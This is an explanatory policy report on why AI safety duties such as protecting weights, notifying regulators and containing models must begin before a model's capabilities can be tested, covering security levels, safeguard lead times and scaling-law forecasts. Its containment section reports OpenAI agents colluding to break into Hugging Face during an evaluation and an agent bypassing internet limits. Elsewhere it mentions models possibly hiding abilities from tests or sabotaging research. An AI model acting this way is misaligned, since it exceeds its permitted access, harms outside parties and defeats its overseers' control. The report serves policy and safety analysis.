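# AI rules that must apply before a model's capabilities can be measured

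## What is the timing problem?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The safety policies of the largest developers, and many proposed laws, reserve the strictest duties for models that can do something dangerous, like helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Someone has to test a model to find out whether it can do that, and testing cannot begin until the model exists. Yet several of these duties, including guarding the model against theft, notifying a regulator and preparing the tests, apply during the months when the developer is still making the model.

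The timing problem is that if a duty begins only when a test shows that a model is dangerous, it begins too late to cover anything that happened to the model before the test.

### The life of a frontier model

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of developing a model, from data collection through two phases of training to deployment and later updates. In practice the stages overlap. The training run is the whole process that produces the model, from the first computation to a version ready for use.

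Before a training run, the developer has a plan, but the new model has no weights yet, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer chooses the data, the size of the model and the amount of computation. It can estimate the computation closely because a run occupies tens of thousands of chips and companies budget for it carefully (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). It can also study its earlier, weaker models and the small models produced by proxy runs, which are smaller training runs used to predict the result of a larger one. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing both kinds for early warning signs and trying to forecast from them what the planned run will produce. A thief could steal research secrets at this point, but not a dangerous new model. The mistake the developer could make is to start a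 run that produces a model it won't be able to protect.

Pre-training comes next and usually lasts longest. Over weeks or months, the model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. The result is a "base model", which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave well with users. The weights exist from the first day, when they are worthless, and become more valuable as training goes on. Engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, and watch the loss, which is the average error of the model's predictions on text it has not seen. Loss tends to fall smoothly as computation grows, but it doesn't predict any one skill well. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists abilities that appeared quite suddenly as language models grew, including modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi. Other researchers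 attribute such jumps to how the answers were scored, and the dispute is not settled. Either way, a developer halfway through pre-training knows the average error precisely but may know very little about whether the finished model could break into a computer network.

Theft becomes a real danger at this point, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, stresses that theft is hard to undo. A company can end the risk from a model's use by withdrawing a public model or stopping its staff from using an internal one. But METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that stopping a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist.

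Post-training turns the base model into a usable system. Developers fine-tune it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage often makes the model more capable as well as more refined. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. An assessment of the base model can therefore go out of date within weeks. Developers typically alternate between training and testing, so they have plenty to measure, but the model keeps changing.

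Several versions of the model exist side by side during this period. Anthropic's 2026 system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos Preview mentions a "helpful only" version that has no safeguards. Models at this stage may also be able to act by themselves, and METR warns that a model with unintended goals could do damage during training. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, agrees. He said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm.

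In the final round of tests, the developer, sometimes with outside groups, gives the nearly finished model dangerous tasks in a controlled setting and scores the results. This is the first time testers can examine roughly what the public will get, but the results can still be unreliable. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most concrete tests, leaving the company to rely on trends and its staff's impressions. It also reported that oversights it discovered late had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do. David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations warns in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that a sufficiently advanced model might also recognise a test and hide its abilities.

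Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, and it can begin before anyone outside knows the model exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than any customer would get, such as the power to change code or launch training runs. An employee could misuse such a model, or the model could sabotage research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers increasingly use their best models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

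The development of Mythos Preview illustrates the order of events. Early signs during training suggested very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, before it opened an early version to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. The review concerned the model's behaviour, specifically whether it might damage the company's own infrastructure. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic restricted the release to a small number of partners. The system card came out six weeks after internal use began. The signs during training gave Anthropic some warning, enough to justify a one-day review, but they fell far short of a measurement that a law could rely on.

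Release, or external deployment, exposes the model to far more people, and some of them will get it to do things its developer never saw in testing, so measurement continues after release.

### Why duties should follow capability

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which added duties apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the equivalent policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls.

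Rules based on capability appeal to lawmakers for their precision, since what a model can do is more closely related to harm than its cost or size. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which training computation correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. A rule based on training computation will therefore cover some large, harmless models and miss some small, dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler would accept a crude measure for light or provisional duties, but want a better one before a law imposes burdensome, definitive duties.

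But a legal threshold also has to be usable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. Capability deserves scrutiny, but it can't be measured by the time these rules must apply. Heim and Koessler conclude that the first filter in a regulatory scheme must use a quantity that regulators can obtain easily and early, which for now rules out capability tests. They propose using the amount of computation used in training.

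Older product law did not face this problem. Car makers crash-test their cars and toy makers check for choking hazards before sale, which METR argues is early enough because the main danger is to the buyer. Kwon and Casper trace current AI rules to the same approach, which assumes that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from external use, and that duties begin when a product enters the market. A powerful model is different because merely possessing it can endanger third parties.

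The gap probably matters less when progress is gradual. If a new model is only slightly stronger than the previous one, the previous model's test results can be a good enough guide to it. They are a less reliable guide when the jump is large, and Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump in capabilities than most of its previous releases.

### A worked timeline

In a hypothetical case, a developer spends four months on pre-training, three on post-training and one on testing. The law requires strict protection of the weights once a final test shows that the model has crossed a capability threshold. The model crosses the threshold in mid-June, but nobody knows this at the time.

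| Period | Stage | What the developer holds | Duty to protect the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | Pre-training | Checkpoints of growing value, then a complete base model | None |
| May to July | Post-training | Stronger and stronger versions, above the threshold from mid-June | None |
| August | Testing | A nearly finished model, already in internal use | None |
| 1 September | Test result | A model with a proven dangerous capability | Begins |

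The duty begins on 1 September. By then the developer has held a dangerous model for two and a half months with no legal obligation to guard it. The period of exposure is arguably longer, because post-training takes much less computation than pre-training, and a thief who copied the base model at the end of April could try to finish the training alone. If strict protection takes months to build, it will also not be working on 1 September.

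A test at the end of training cannot trigger a duty to notify a regulator before training starts, because the deadline has passed by the time of the test.

Testing earlier does not solve the problem. A test on 30 April would have been early enough to protect the later versions, but the model was still below the threshold then and would have passed. Waiting to test a stronger model leaves a longer gap without protection.

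### Where the problem was first stated

The problem took its present form in 2023. That May, Shevlane and colleagues set out a workflow covering a model's whole life. Developers would study weaker models and make forecasts before the training run, test the model at regular intervals during the run, and assess it again before deployment. In a mature system, they suggested, a developer might need approval from an outside auditor or regulator to go ahead with a risky training run.

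Anderljung and colleagues turned this into a legal question two months later. The paper's 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, and several had also signed the earlier paper. They defined frontier models as those that *could* have dangerous capabilities, not just those that do, because many of the practices they proposed would apply before anyone knew whether a model had such capabilities. In an appendix on legal definitions, they wrote that because regulation might cover development, it should be possible to determine in advance whether a planned model falls under it. But they added that there was "no rigorous method" for predicting whether a planned model would be dangerous. They disagreed among themselves and made no definite recommendation. Some would have preferred to regulate any development aimed at new and broad capabilities, which avoids the need to estimate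 danger first.

The timing problem already affects model releases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers have released models with additional safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. Earlier writers had treated the problem as a question for the future because they thought no broadly capable model had yet reached the dangerous level. METR has called for earlier testing and better forecasts. Janků goes further and wants safety guarantees before development starts.

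The same international review describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed. The timing problem is narrower because it concerns a single model over a period of months. It would remain even if everyone agreed on which capabilities are dangerous.

### Two ways for a forecast to be wrong

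If the test comes too late, the obvious substitute is a capability forecast, the developer's stated prediction of what the finished model will be able to do. A forecast-based duty applies because of that prediction, before any test confirms it. If the forecast is too low, a dangerous model is left unprotected. In the invented example, the model would have only ordinary security until September, although it needed far better from June at the latest. If the forecast is too high, the developer would have to maintain strict security for eight months around a harmless model that never crosses the threshold.

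Excess caution wastes money and time, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that heavy rules can burden small developers and even slow safety research. Heim and Koessler want developers to be free to drop precautionary measures that prove unnecessary, so these burdens can end after the final test. But if too little caution allows someone to steal a model's weights, later testing cannot undo the theft.

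Forecasts should not necessarily err on the high side. A high forecast does some harm every time, whereas a low one does harm only if somebody steals or misuses the model, or the model itself does damage, before the mistake is discovered. How high forecasts should lean depends on how likely theft is, how bad the consequences would be, and how many harmless models the rule would cover for each dangerous one, and none of these numbers is well known. Anderljung and colleagues expected any workable definition to cover too many models, so they asked for clear exemptions for models with no reasonable probability of being dangerous.

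A lawmaker can also add a safety margin by requiring safeguards some distance below the threshold. A wider margin means that fewer dangerous models escape the safeguards, but more harmless ones are subject to them. For a given threshold, only a better forecast reduces both errors at once.

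## Which duties cannot wait, and how long do safeguards take to build?

How far ahead a developer needs to forecast depends on what it must do with the forecast. A company can write a report the day after a test, but if it must train a model in a secure building, the building has to be ready before the training run starts. A safeguard's lead time is the time between the decision to build it and the day it works, so the developer has to decide that long before it needs the safeguard. If it has to decide before the final test, it must rely on a forecast or follow a rule that applies whatever the model can do.

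Protecting the weights, notifying a regulator, preparing tests and containing the model all have to begin before the final test, for different reasons.

### Protecting the weights

No later safeguard can undo the theft of a model's weights. A stolen copy is valuable because the thief avoids the cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be revealed by them.

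A thief can also remove the model's safety training, as Lisa Thiergart pointed out in *Security* (2025), a talk on protecting data centres. Any refusals a developer adds in the last weeks before release don't protect against someone who copied an earlier checkpoint.

Waiting for a sign of theft doesn't work either. According to a RAND study, most intrusions by the most advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. RAND also counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

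Each checkpoint makes securing the weights harder because it is another copy to protect. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data as one way around an organisation's main defences, and model training as one of five environments that need protection. One of its most urgent recommendations is to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems. This is easier to arrange before a training run saves its first checkpoint than afterwards, when someone has to find the existing copies. In May 2025, Thiergart said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights.

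Research secrets need protection even earlier. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, some of which an employee could give away in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible. The developer has these secrets before the training run begins, so it can't use tests of the new model to decide when to start protecting them.

### Notifying a regulator

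A regulator that hears about a training run before it starts can ask to see the security plan, arrange for outside testers and, if the law allows, object. If it hears only after the final test, it can influence little except the release.

The US government wants a voluntary 30-day review of frontier models before release. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days so far in 2026. A 30-day review would take up more than half of that gap and would still come late, quite possibly after internal deployment had begun, as it had with Mythos Preview. A US order of 2 June also selects models by their cyber capability on a classified benchmark, which can be run only once the model exists.

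### Preparing tests and testers

Outside testers need a test, people qualified to judge the results, and access to the model. A good test of weapons knowledge starts with a detailed account of how an attack might happen and where an amateur would get stuck. For its work on biological weapons in 2025, Anthropic consulted specialists at Deloitte, SecureBio and other organizations, and met a wider group of experts through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Final tests tend to take longest for the models whose results are needed most urgently. Anthropic reports in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that as models approach a dangerous threshold, it takes longer to determine which side of it they are on.

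Government testers also need staff who are cleared to handle secrets. Thiergart considers US security clearance too slow for the AI industry, which employs many technical staff who are not US citizens. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that in 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a new multi-agency task force as part of a plan to test models before release. If such a body waits to recruit until a developer reports a worrying result, it will probably be too late to test the model that prompted the report.

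### Containing the model during training

Containment means limiting what a model can reach and change while it runs. It has to begin before the final test, partly because the test can be dangerous. Testers give the model harmful tasks, often with the tools to carry them out.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that take actions on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated independently and reported in August that OpenAI had about 1,200 agents running in supposed isolation, that they had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the same events. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents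 were probably responsible. No customer had asked the agents to do anything.

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the restrictions on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The company also said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

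The September incident looks minor beside the July break-in, but a duty that began at the final test would have missed both the training run and, in July, the period when somebody should have checked that the testing environment was sealed. OpenAI's pause also shows that a developer with weak containment loses training time while it repairs the controls.

### RAND's five security levels

How long it takes to protect a model's weights depends on who might try to steal them. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class.

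| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for handling weights, two independent layers of security |
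| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on the rate of data output, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A company can reach SL1 and SL2 largely with commercial products and good habits. From SL4 upwards, it has to change its buildings and hardware and accept slower work. The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Estimates of how long SL4 and SL5 will take therefore depend on a contested list of measures.

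### How long the safeguards take

RAND judged in 2024 that a developer could complete most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if it made them a priority. These include cutting the number of people with access to the weights, hardening the software that handles them and hiring skilled outsiders to attempt a break-in. The study suggested that developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable states, security level 5 (SL5), might take, for example, five years. Both time estimates are expert judgements, and nobody had yet tested the second. The study described SL5 as currently impossible and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

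Two years later, the highest level, SL5, was still a plan. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. This fits RAND's five-year figure, but the two estimates are not independent because the Task Force builds on RAND's work. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and warns that developers cannot add them at short notice.

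Buildings are one cause of delay. The draft borrows from US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence: continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, and shielding against stray radio signals, which builders should include from the start. Chips also cause delay. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Manufacturers need years to develop such features, and a developer has to request them while the chip is being designed. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips currently rely on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help.

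Some requirements would change the training run itself. The draft would keep each system with direct access to the weights inside a single building, limit how much data can leave, and require couriers to carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these limits could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres. If a developer learns halfway through a multi-site run that the model needs SL5, it might have to stop and redesign the run. To avoid that, it has to choose the security level before pre-training.

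Nobody knows the full cost. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo estimates that full-scale secure facilities would need tens of billions of dollars. Nevo is the first author of RAND's 2024 study and wants the US government to lead the work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *After Mythos* was still proposing a small pilot in 2026 to find out whether advanced measures are feasible and what they cost.

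Progress at the lower levels has been quicker. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, though some lagged well behind. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3 in 2026. These estimates are not audits, but they suggest that companies rose by at most one level in about a year. The article also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited launch. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, but the breach suggests that a developer's formal level may overstate its actual protection.

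Anthropic moved faster when it introduced AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections it requires for models that cross its threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below that threshold to go without them, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After that release, Anthropic decided to have the protections ready for its next leading model, whether or not the model needed them. It wanted to be prepared before they became necessary and to have time to correct mistakes.

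The protections took effect about three months later, in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. The security measures included limits on the flow of data out of the company's network, tighter control of software on staff computers, and a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. Anthropic still did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule it out. It reserved the right to remove the protections if later tests showed that the model didn't need them. ASL-3 is thus an example of a developer acting on a forecast, in this case only that the next model might be close to the threshold.

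Laws also take time to pass. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei observes that the US Congress can take several years to act, and he worries that the first government measures of 2026 are at least a year behind the technology. Amodei has an interest in the outcome because he runs Anthropic, which is promoting its own bill on model testing. After a law passed, any regulator it created would still have to recruit staff and write its tests.

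### How much stronger models become in the meantime

METR measures the growth of AI capability with a "time horizon". It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, at 320 minutes.

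In the January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time fall between those two figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, gives four to four and a half.

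METR's tasks are now too short for the strongest models. In May 2026 it listed an early version of Mythos Preview on its chart as "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. METR had revised the task collection only that January, so a set of tests can evidently go out of date within months. The chart can no longer show whether growth has sped up or slowed down.

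If *L* is the lead time and *D* is the doubling time, in the same units, the length of task that models can handle grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) while the developer builds the safeguard. With a lead time of twelve months and a doubling time of four months, the length doubles three times, which makes it eight times as long. A developer whose best model handles 16-hour tasks, about two working days, would have to design the safeguard for a model that handles 128-hour tasks, or more than three working weeks.

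| Lead time | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 12 months | 3.6 times | 8 times | 17 times |
| 24 months | 13 times | 64 times | nearly 300 times |

The choice of trend makes only a modest difference for a safeguard that takes six months to build, but for one that takes two years, the fastest trend gives a result more than 20 times as large as the slowest. Over RAND's five years, a four-month doubling would multiply the horizon by almost 33,000, which is not a sound basis for planning a building. It shows only that a developer can't design a five-year safeguard around a forecast for one particular model.

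Task length is also only a rough guide to danger. A model that handles tasks eight times longer is not eight times as likely to help somebody build a weapon, and a 50% success rate may be too low for an attack in which many steps must succeed. Capability thresholds track danger more directly, but models can still cross them quickly. OpenAI went from its first model rated "High" for cyber capability to its first rated "Critical" in about seven months of 2026, which is less time than RAND allows for its most urgent measures.

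### Waiting until the need is plain

Some of this evidence supports waiting. Anthropic took about three months to introduce ASL-3 after deciding to do so, and large developers can spend heavily in an emergency. Early safeguards may also turn out to be the wrong ones. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 people could foresee that AI might help make biological weapons, but not exactly how the risk would appear or how to test for it. He thinks laws written then could easily have created pointless work while missing the main dangers. RAND's experts could not agree on what the top security levels require, and the most disputed measures were those that slow a company's work the most.

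The ASL-3 example is weaker than it looks, however, because the three months came at the end of a longer preparation. Anthropic had published its scaling policy in September 2023, 20 months before the protections took effect. It had already invited outsiders to attack its safeguards in 2024, and it based its new filters on existing research. The target was also modest, since Anthropic aimed to protect the weights only from non-state attackers. In the month that the standard took effect, Anthropic made what it called a minor revision, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope; previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working under a state's influence. The quick work was mostly on software, staff procedures and limits on data, so it doesn't show that anyone could build a shielded data centre or a new kind of chip at that speed.

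Nevo proposes that the government build small secure facilities that could run models but not pre-train them. If a model turned out to be critical only after training, its developer could move it there in an emergency rather than spend years building a secure facility. This would protect the model from the day it arrived, but would do nothing about copies taken during training.

The better answer to the case for waiting is to prepare the slow parts now and put off the most disruptive working restrictions until there is better evidence. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to do this preparation in advance so they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo likewise recommends having the tools ready without necessarily using all of them at once. Developers would still have to pay for buildings and hardware they might never need. Nevo doubts that competition will push them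 to do it, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind its rivals if it alone spends heavily on security.

No developer has yet shown that it can meet the six-month target. In the hypothetical timeline, pre-training starts in January and the model crosses the threshold in mid-June. To have SL5 working by then, even a developer that can meet the target must decide in mid-December, before the run starts. At that point it has only its earlier models and proxy runs to forecast from.

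## How well do small training runs predict a large one?

Before a large training run, a developer can train dozens of small models and fit a scaling law to the results. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss or test scores to its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. The developer can then use the formula to calculate what to expect from the large run. This method, applied carefully, has predicted the loss of a run 300 times larger to within a fraction of a percent. Test scores are closer to what a capability threshold would measure, but they are harder to predict, especially when the small models cannot do the task at all.

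### From a ladder of proxy runs to a test score

The developer first trains a series of small proxy runs, each with several times more computation than the last. All of them should use the same data mixture and model design as the planned run, and the same fixed rule for changing settings with size.

It then measures the loss of each finished model on a test text. At each position in the text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.63 to about 20%.

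Next, the developer fits a curve to the measurements. A common form is

L(C) = E + A·C^(-a)

- *C* is the training computation, counted in operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication).
- *L(C)* is the loss of a model trained with that much computation.
- *E* is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- *A* sets how far the loss lies above *E*.
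- *a* sets how quickly that excess shrinks. Ten times more computation multiplies the excess by 10^(-a).

A formula without *E* is too optimistic at very large amounts of computation, where it predicts too low a loss, according to *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a project page with scaling experiments.

A longer version of the formula has separate terms for model size and the amount of data: L = E + A₁·N^(-a₁) + A₂·D^(-a₂). Here *N* is the number of parameters (weights), *D* is the number of training tokens, and the computation is roughly 6·N·D. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) calls this arguably the most popular form. The usual software tries thousands of starting guesses for the constants, improves each one step by step, and keeps the set that best fits the measurements.

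Putting the planned computation into the formula gives a forecast of the loss. The developer then converts the loss to a test score with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(k·(L − M)))

*M* is the loss at which a model answers half the questions correctly, and *k* sets how steeply the score rises as the loss falls past that point. Researchers call this procedure, which predicts loss from computation and then the score from loss, a two-step forecast.

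Many teams replace general loss with the model's loss on the test's correct answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta did this for Llama 3, and fitted the S-curve to both its proxy runs and older Llama 2 models that had used more computation. The Marin project used a similar method for Delphi, its family of open models for research on scaling, as *About Delphi* describes. Marin fitted its S-curve to other organisations' models because Delphi models trained with fewer than about 10^21 operations score near chance on the tests, even as the probabilities they give to correct answers improve smoothly.

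The small runs in these two cases predicted the loss, but larger models helped to show what score to expect at that loss. A developer can use earlier models in this way for a school maths test, but not for an ability that none of them has shown.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 10^26 operations and has proxy runs of 10^20 to 10^22. It fits the law L = 1.5 + 0.5·(C/10^22)^(-0.15) to the proxy runs, where L is the loss and *C* is the number of operations. Dividing *C* by 10^22 only changes the units, so that 0.5 is the largest proxy run's loss above 1.5. From older models, the developer knows that accuracy on a certain test is 1/(1+exp(40(L−1.65))).

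| Computation (operations) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 (proxy run) | 2.50 | about 0% |
| 10^21 (proxy run) | 2.21 | about 0% |
| 10^22 (proxy run) | 2.00 | about 0% |
| 10^23 | 1.85 | 0.03% |
| 10^24 | 1.75 | 1.8% |
| 10^25 | 1.68 | 25% |
| 10^26 (planned run) | 1.63 | 73% |

The forecast for the planned run is a loss of about 1.63 and an accuracy of about 73%. An error of 0.02 in the loss, little more than 1%, would change the accuracy to about 54% if the loss is higher than forecast, or about 86% if it is lower.

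Suppose a law sets its capability threshold at 60% on this test. A developer whose loss forecasts can be wrong by 0.02 would have to protect the model at any forecast above about 40%, because the true score could then be over the threshold. This 20-point margin covers only the error in the loss, so any error in the S-curve would require a larger one.

### How accurate are forecasts of loss?

The best public result comes from Marin's Delphi models. The model card for one of the smaller models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, reports a forecast that the team registered before the largest run. The team used proxy runs with 300 times less computation and predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model, trained with 10^23 operations, to within 0.2%. In the invented example, an error of that size would change the forecast accuracy by only two or three points.

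Forecasts look less accurate on other measurements of the same models. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for seven larger Delphi runs, scored on a standard collection of test texts. The Delphi team's forecast was wrong by 0.018 on average, close to the 0.02 error that made a 19-point difference in the example. A plain fit of the size-and-data formula was wrong by 0.149, which would turn a forecast of 73% in the example into less than 1%. The best method had an average error of 0.009, but its error rose from about 0.005 at 10^21 and 10^22 operations to 0.032 at 10^23. All of these forecasters had access to the same small runs, so most of the difference in accuracy came from the choice of fitting method.

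Several curves can also fit the same small runs about equally well and then diverge. Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted scaling laws to four published ladders, including Llama 3's, in the usual way, then searched for other fits that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the computation of the largest run, the highest and lowest of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss. In the invented example, a factor of 14 is the difference between 73% accuracy and 19%.

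Some of this spread arose because the usual software had stopped short of the best possible fit. But even with artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the best that disagreed by a factor of about 75. Minor choices, such as the software's starting guesses, can change which fit it returns, so two honest teams could make different forecasts from the same runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that finds the full range of near-best fits. This range would be more informative to a regulator than a single number.

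Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, found in a simulation that standard confidence intervals are too narrow when used to predict training runs larger than those in the data.

The prediction also depends on how the ladder of small runs is designed. Many researchers keep the amount of data in fixed proportion to the size of the model. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the fit unstable, because size and data always grow together and the formula cannot separate their effects. The instability is likely to matter most when the planned run uses a different proportion.

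Small models also need careful tuning. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They could not fit a reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations at each size, but with 256 they got an accurate one that held for a model of 268 million parameters. Beyond that range, small differences between samples of runs led to very different estimates of *E*, which eventually dominates the forecast.

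Loss is still the quantity that a developer can forecast most reliably before a run, and OpenAI has proposed setting limits in terms of it. It is harder to determine what a given loss means for a particular ability.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to "emergent" abilities. On some tasks, models scored near chance, with no visible trend, until they passed a certain size. If dangerous abilities behave this way, developers can't predict them from a series of small runs.

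In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors replied that the choice of metric can create such jumps. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the test gives credit only when all of them are right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time scores about 1%. At 90% per step the score is 12%, and at 98% it is 67%. Steady improvement on the steps looks like a leap in the score. A test that gave credit for each step would show a gradual rise.

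This reply explains some jumps but probably not all of them. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some jumps remained after researchers changed the metric. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) cites research that links certain jumps to particular levels of loss. The invented example behaves this way, with loss falling smoothly throughout while accuracy climbs from under 2% to 73% over the last hundredfold increase in computation.

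A metric that gives partial credit helps forecasters because it can show progress in models that fail the whole task. But gradual progress on that metric does not mean the danger grows gradually, since a 20-step attack fails if any step fails. An all-or-nothing score may therefore measure harm better, even though it is harder to predict.

### How far ahead can developers predict scores?

Krajewski and colleagues recount an early success from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI forecast the model's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with 1,000 times less computation. But performance on some individual problems did not follow the trend and could get worse as models grew.

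Meta tried a longer extrapolation in 2024. Its small training runs used between 6×10^18 and 10^22 operations, and the largest Llama 3 model used 3.8×10^25, or 3,800 times as many as the largest of those runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the two-step forecast was quite accurate and slightly underestimated the final scores. When a legal duty depends on a forecast, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate, though this one was small. In both cases the company was reporting on its own forecast, so the results are weak evidence of how often the method succeeds.

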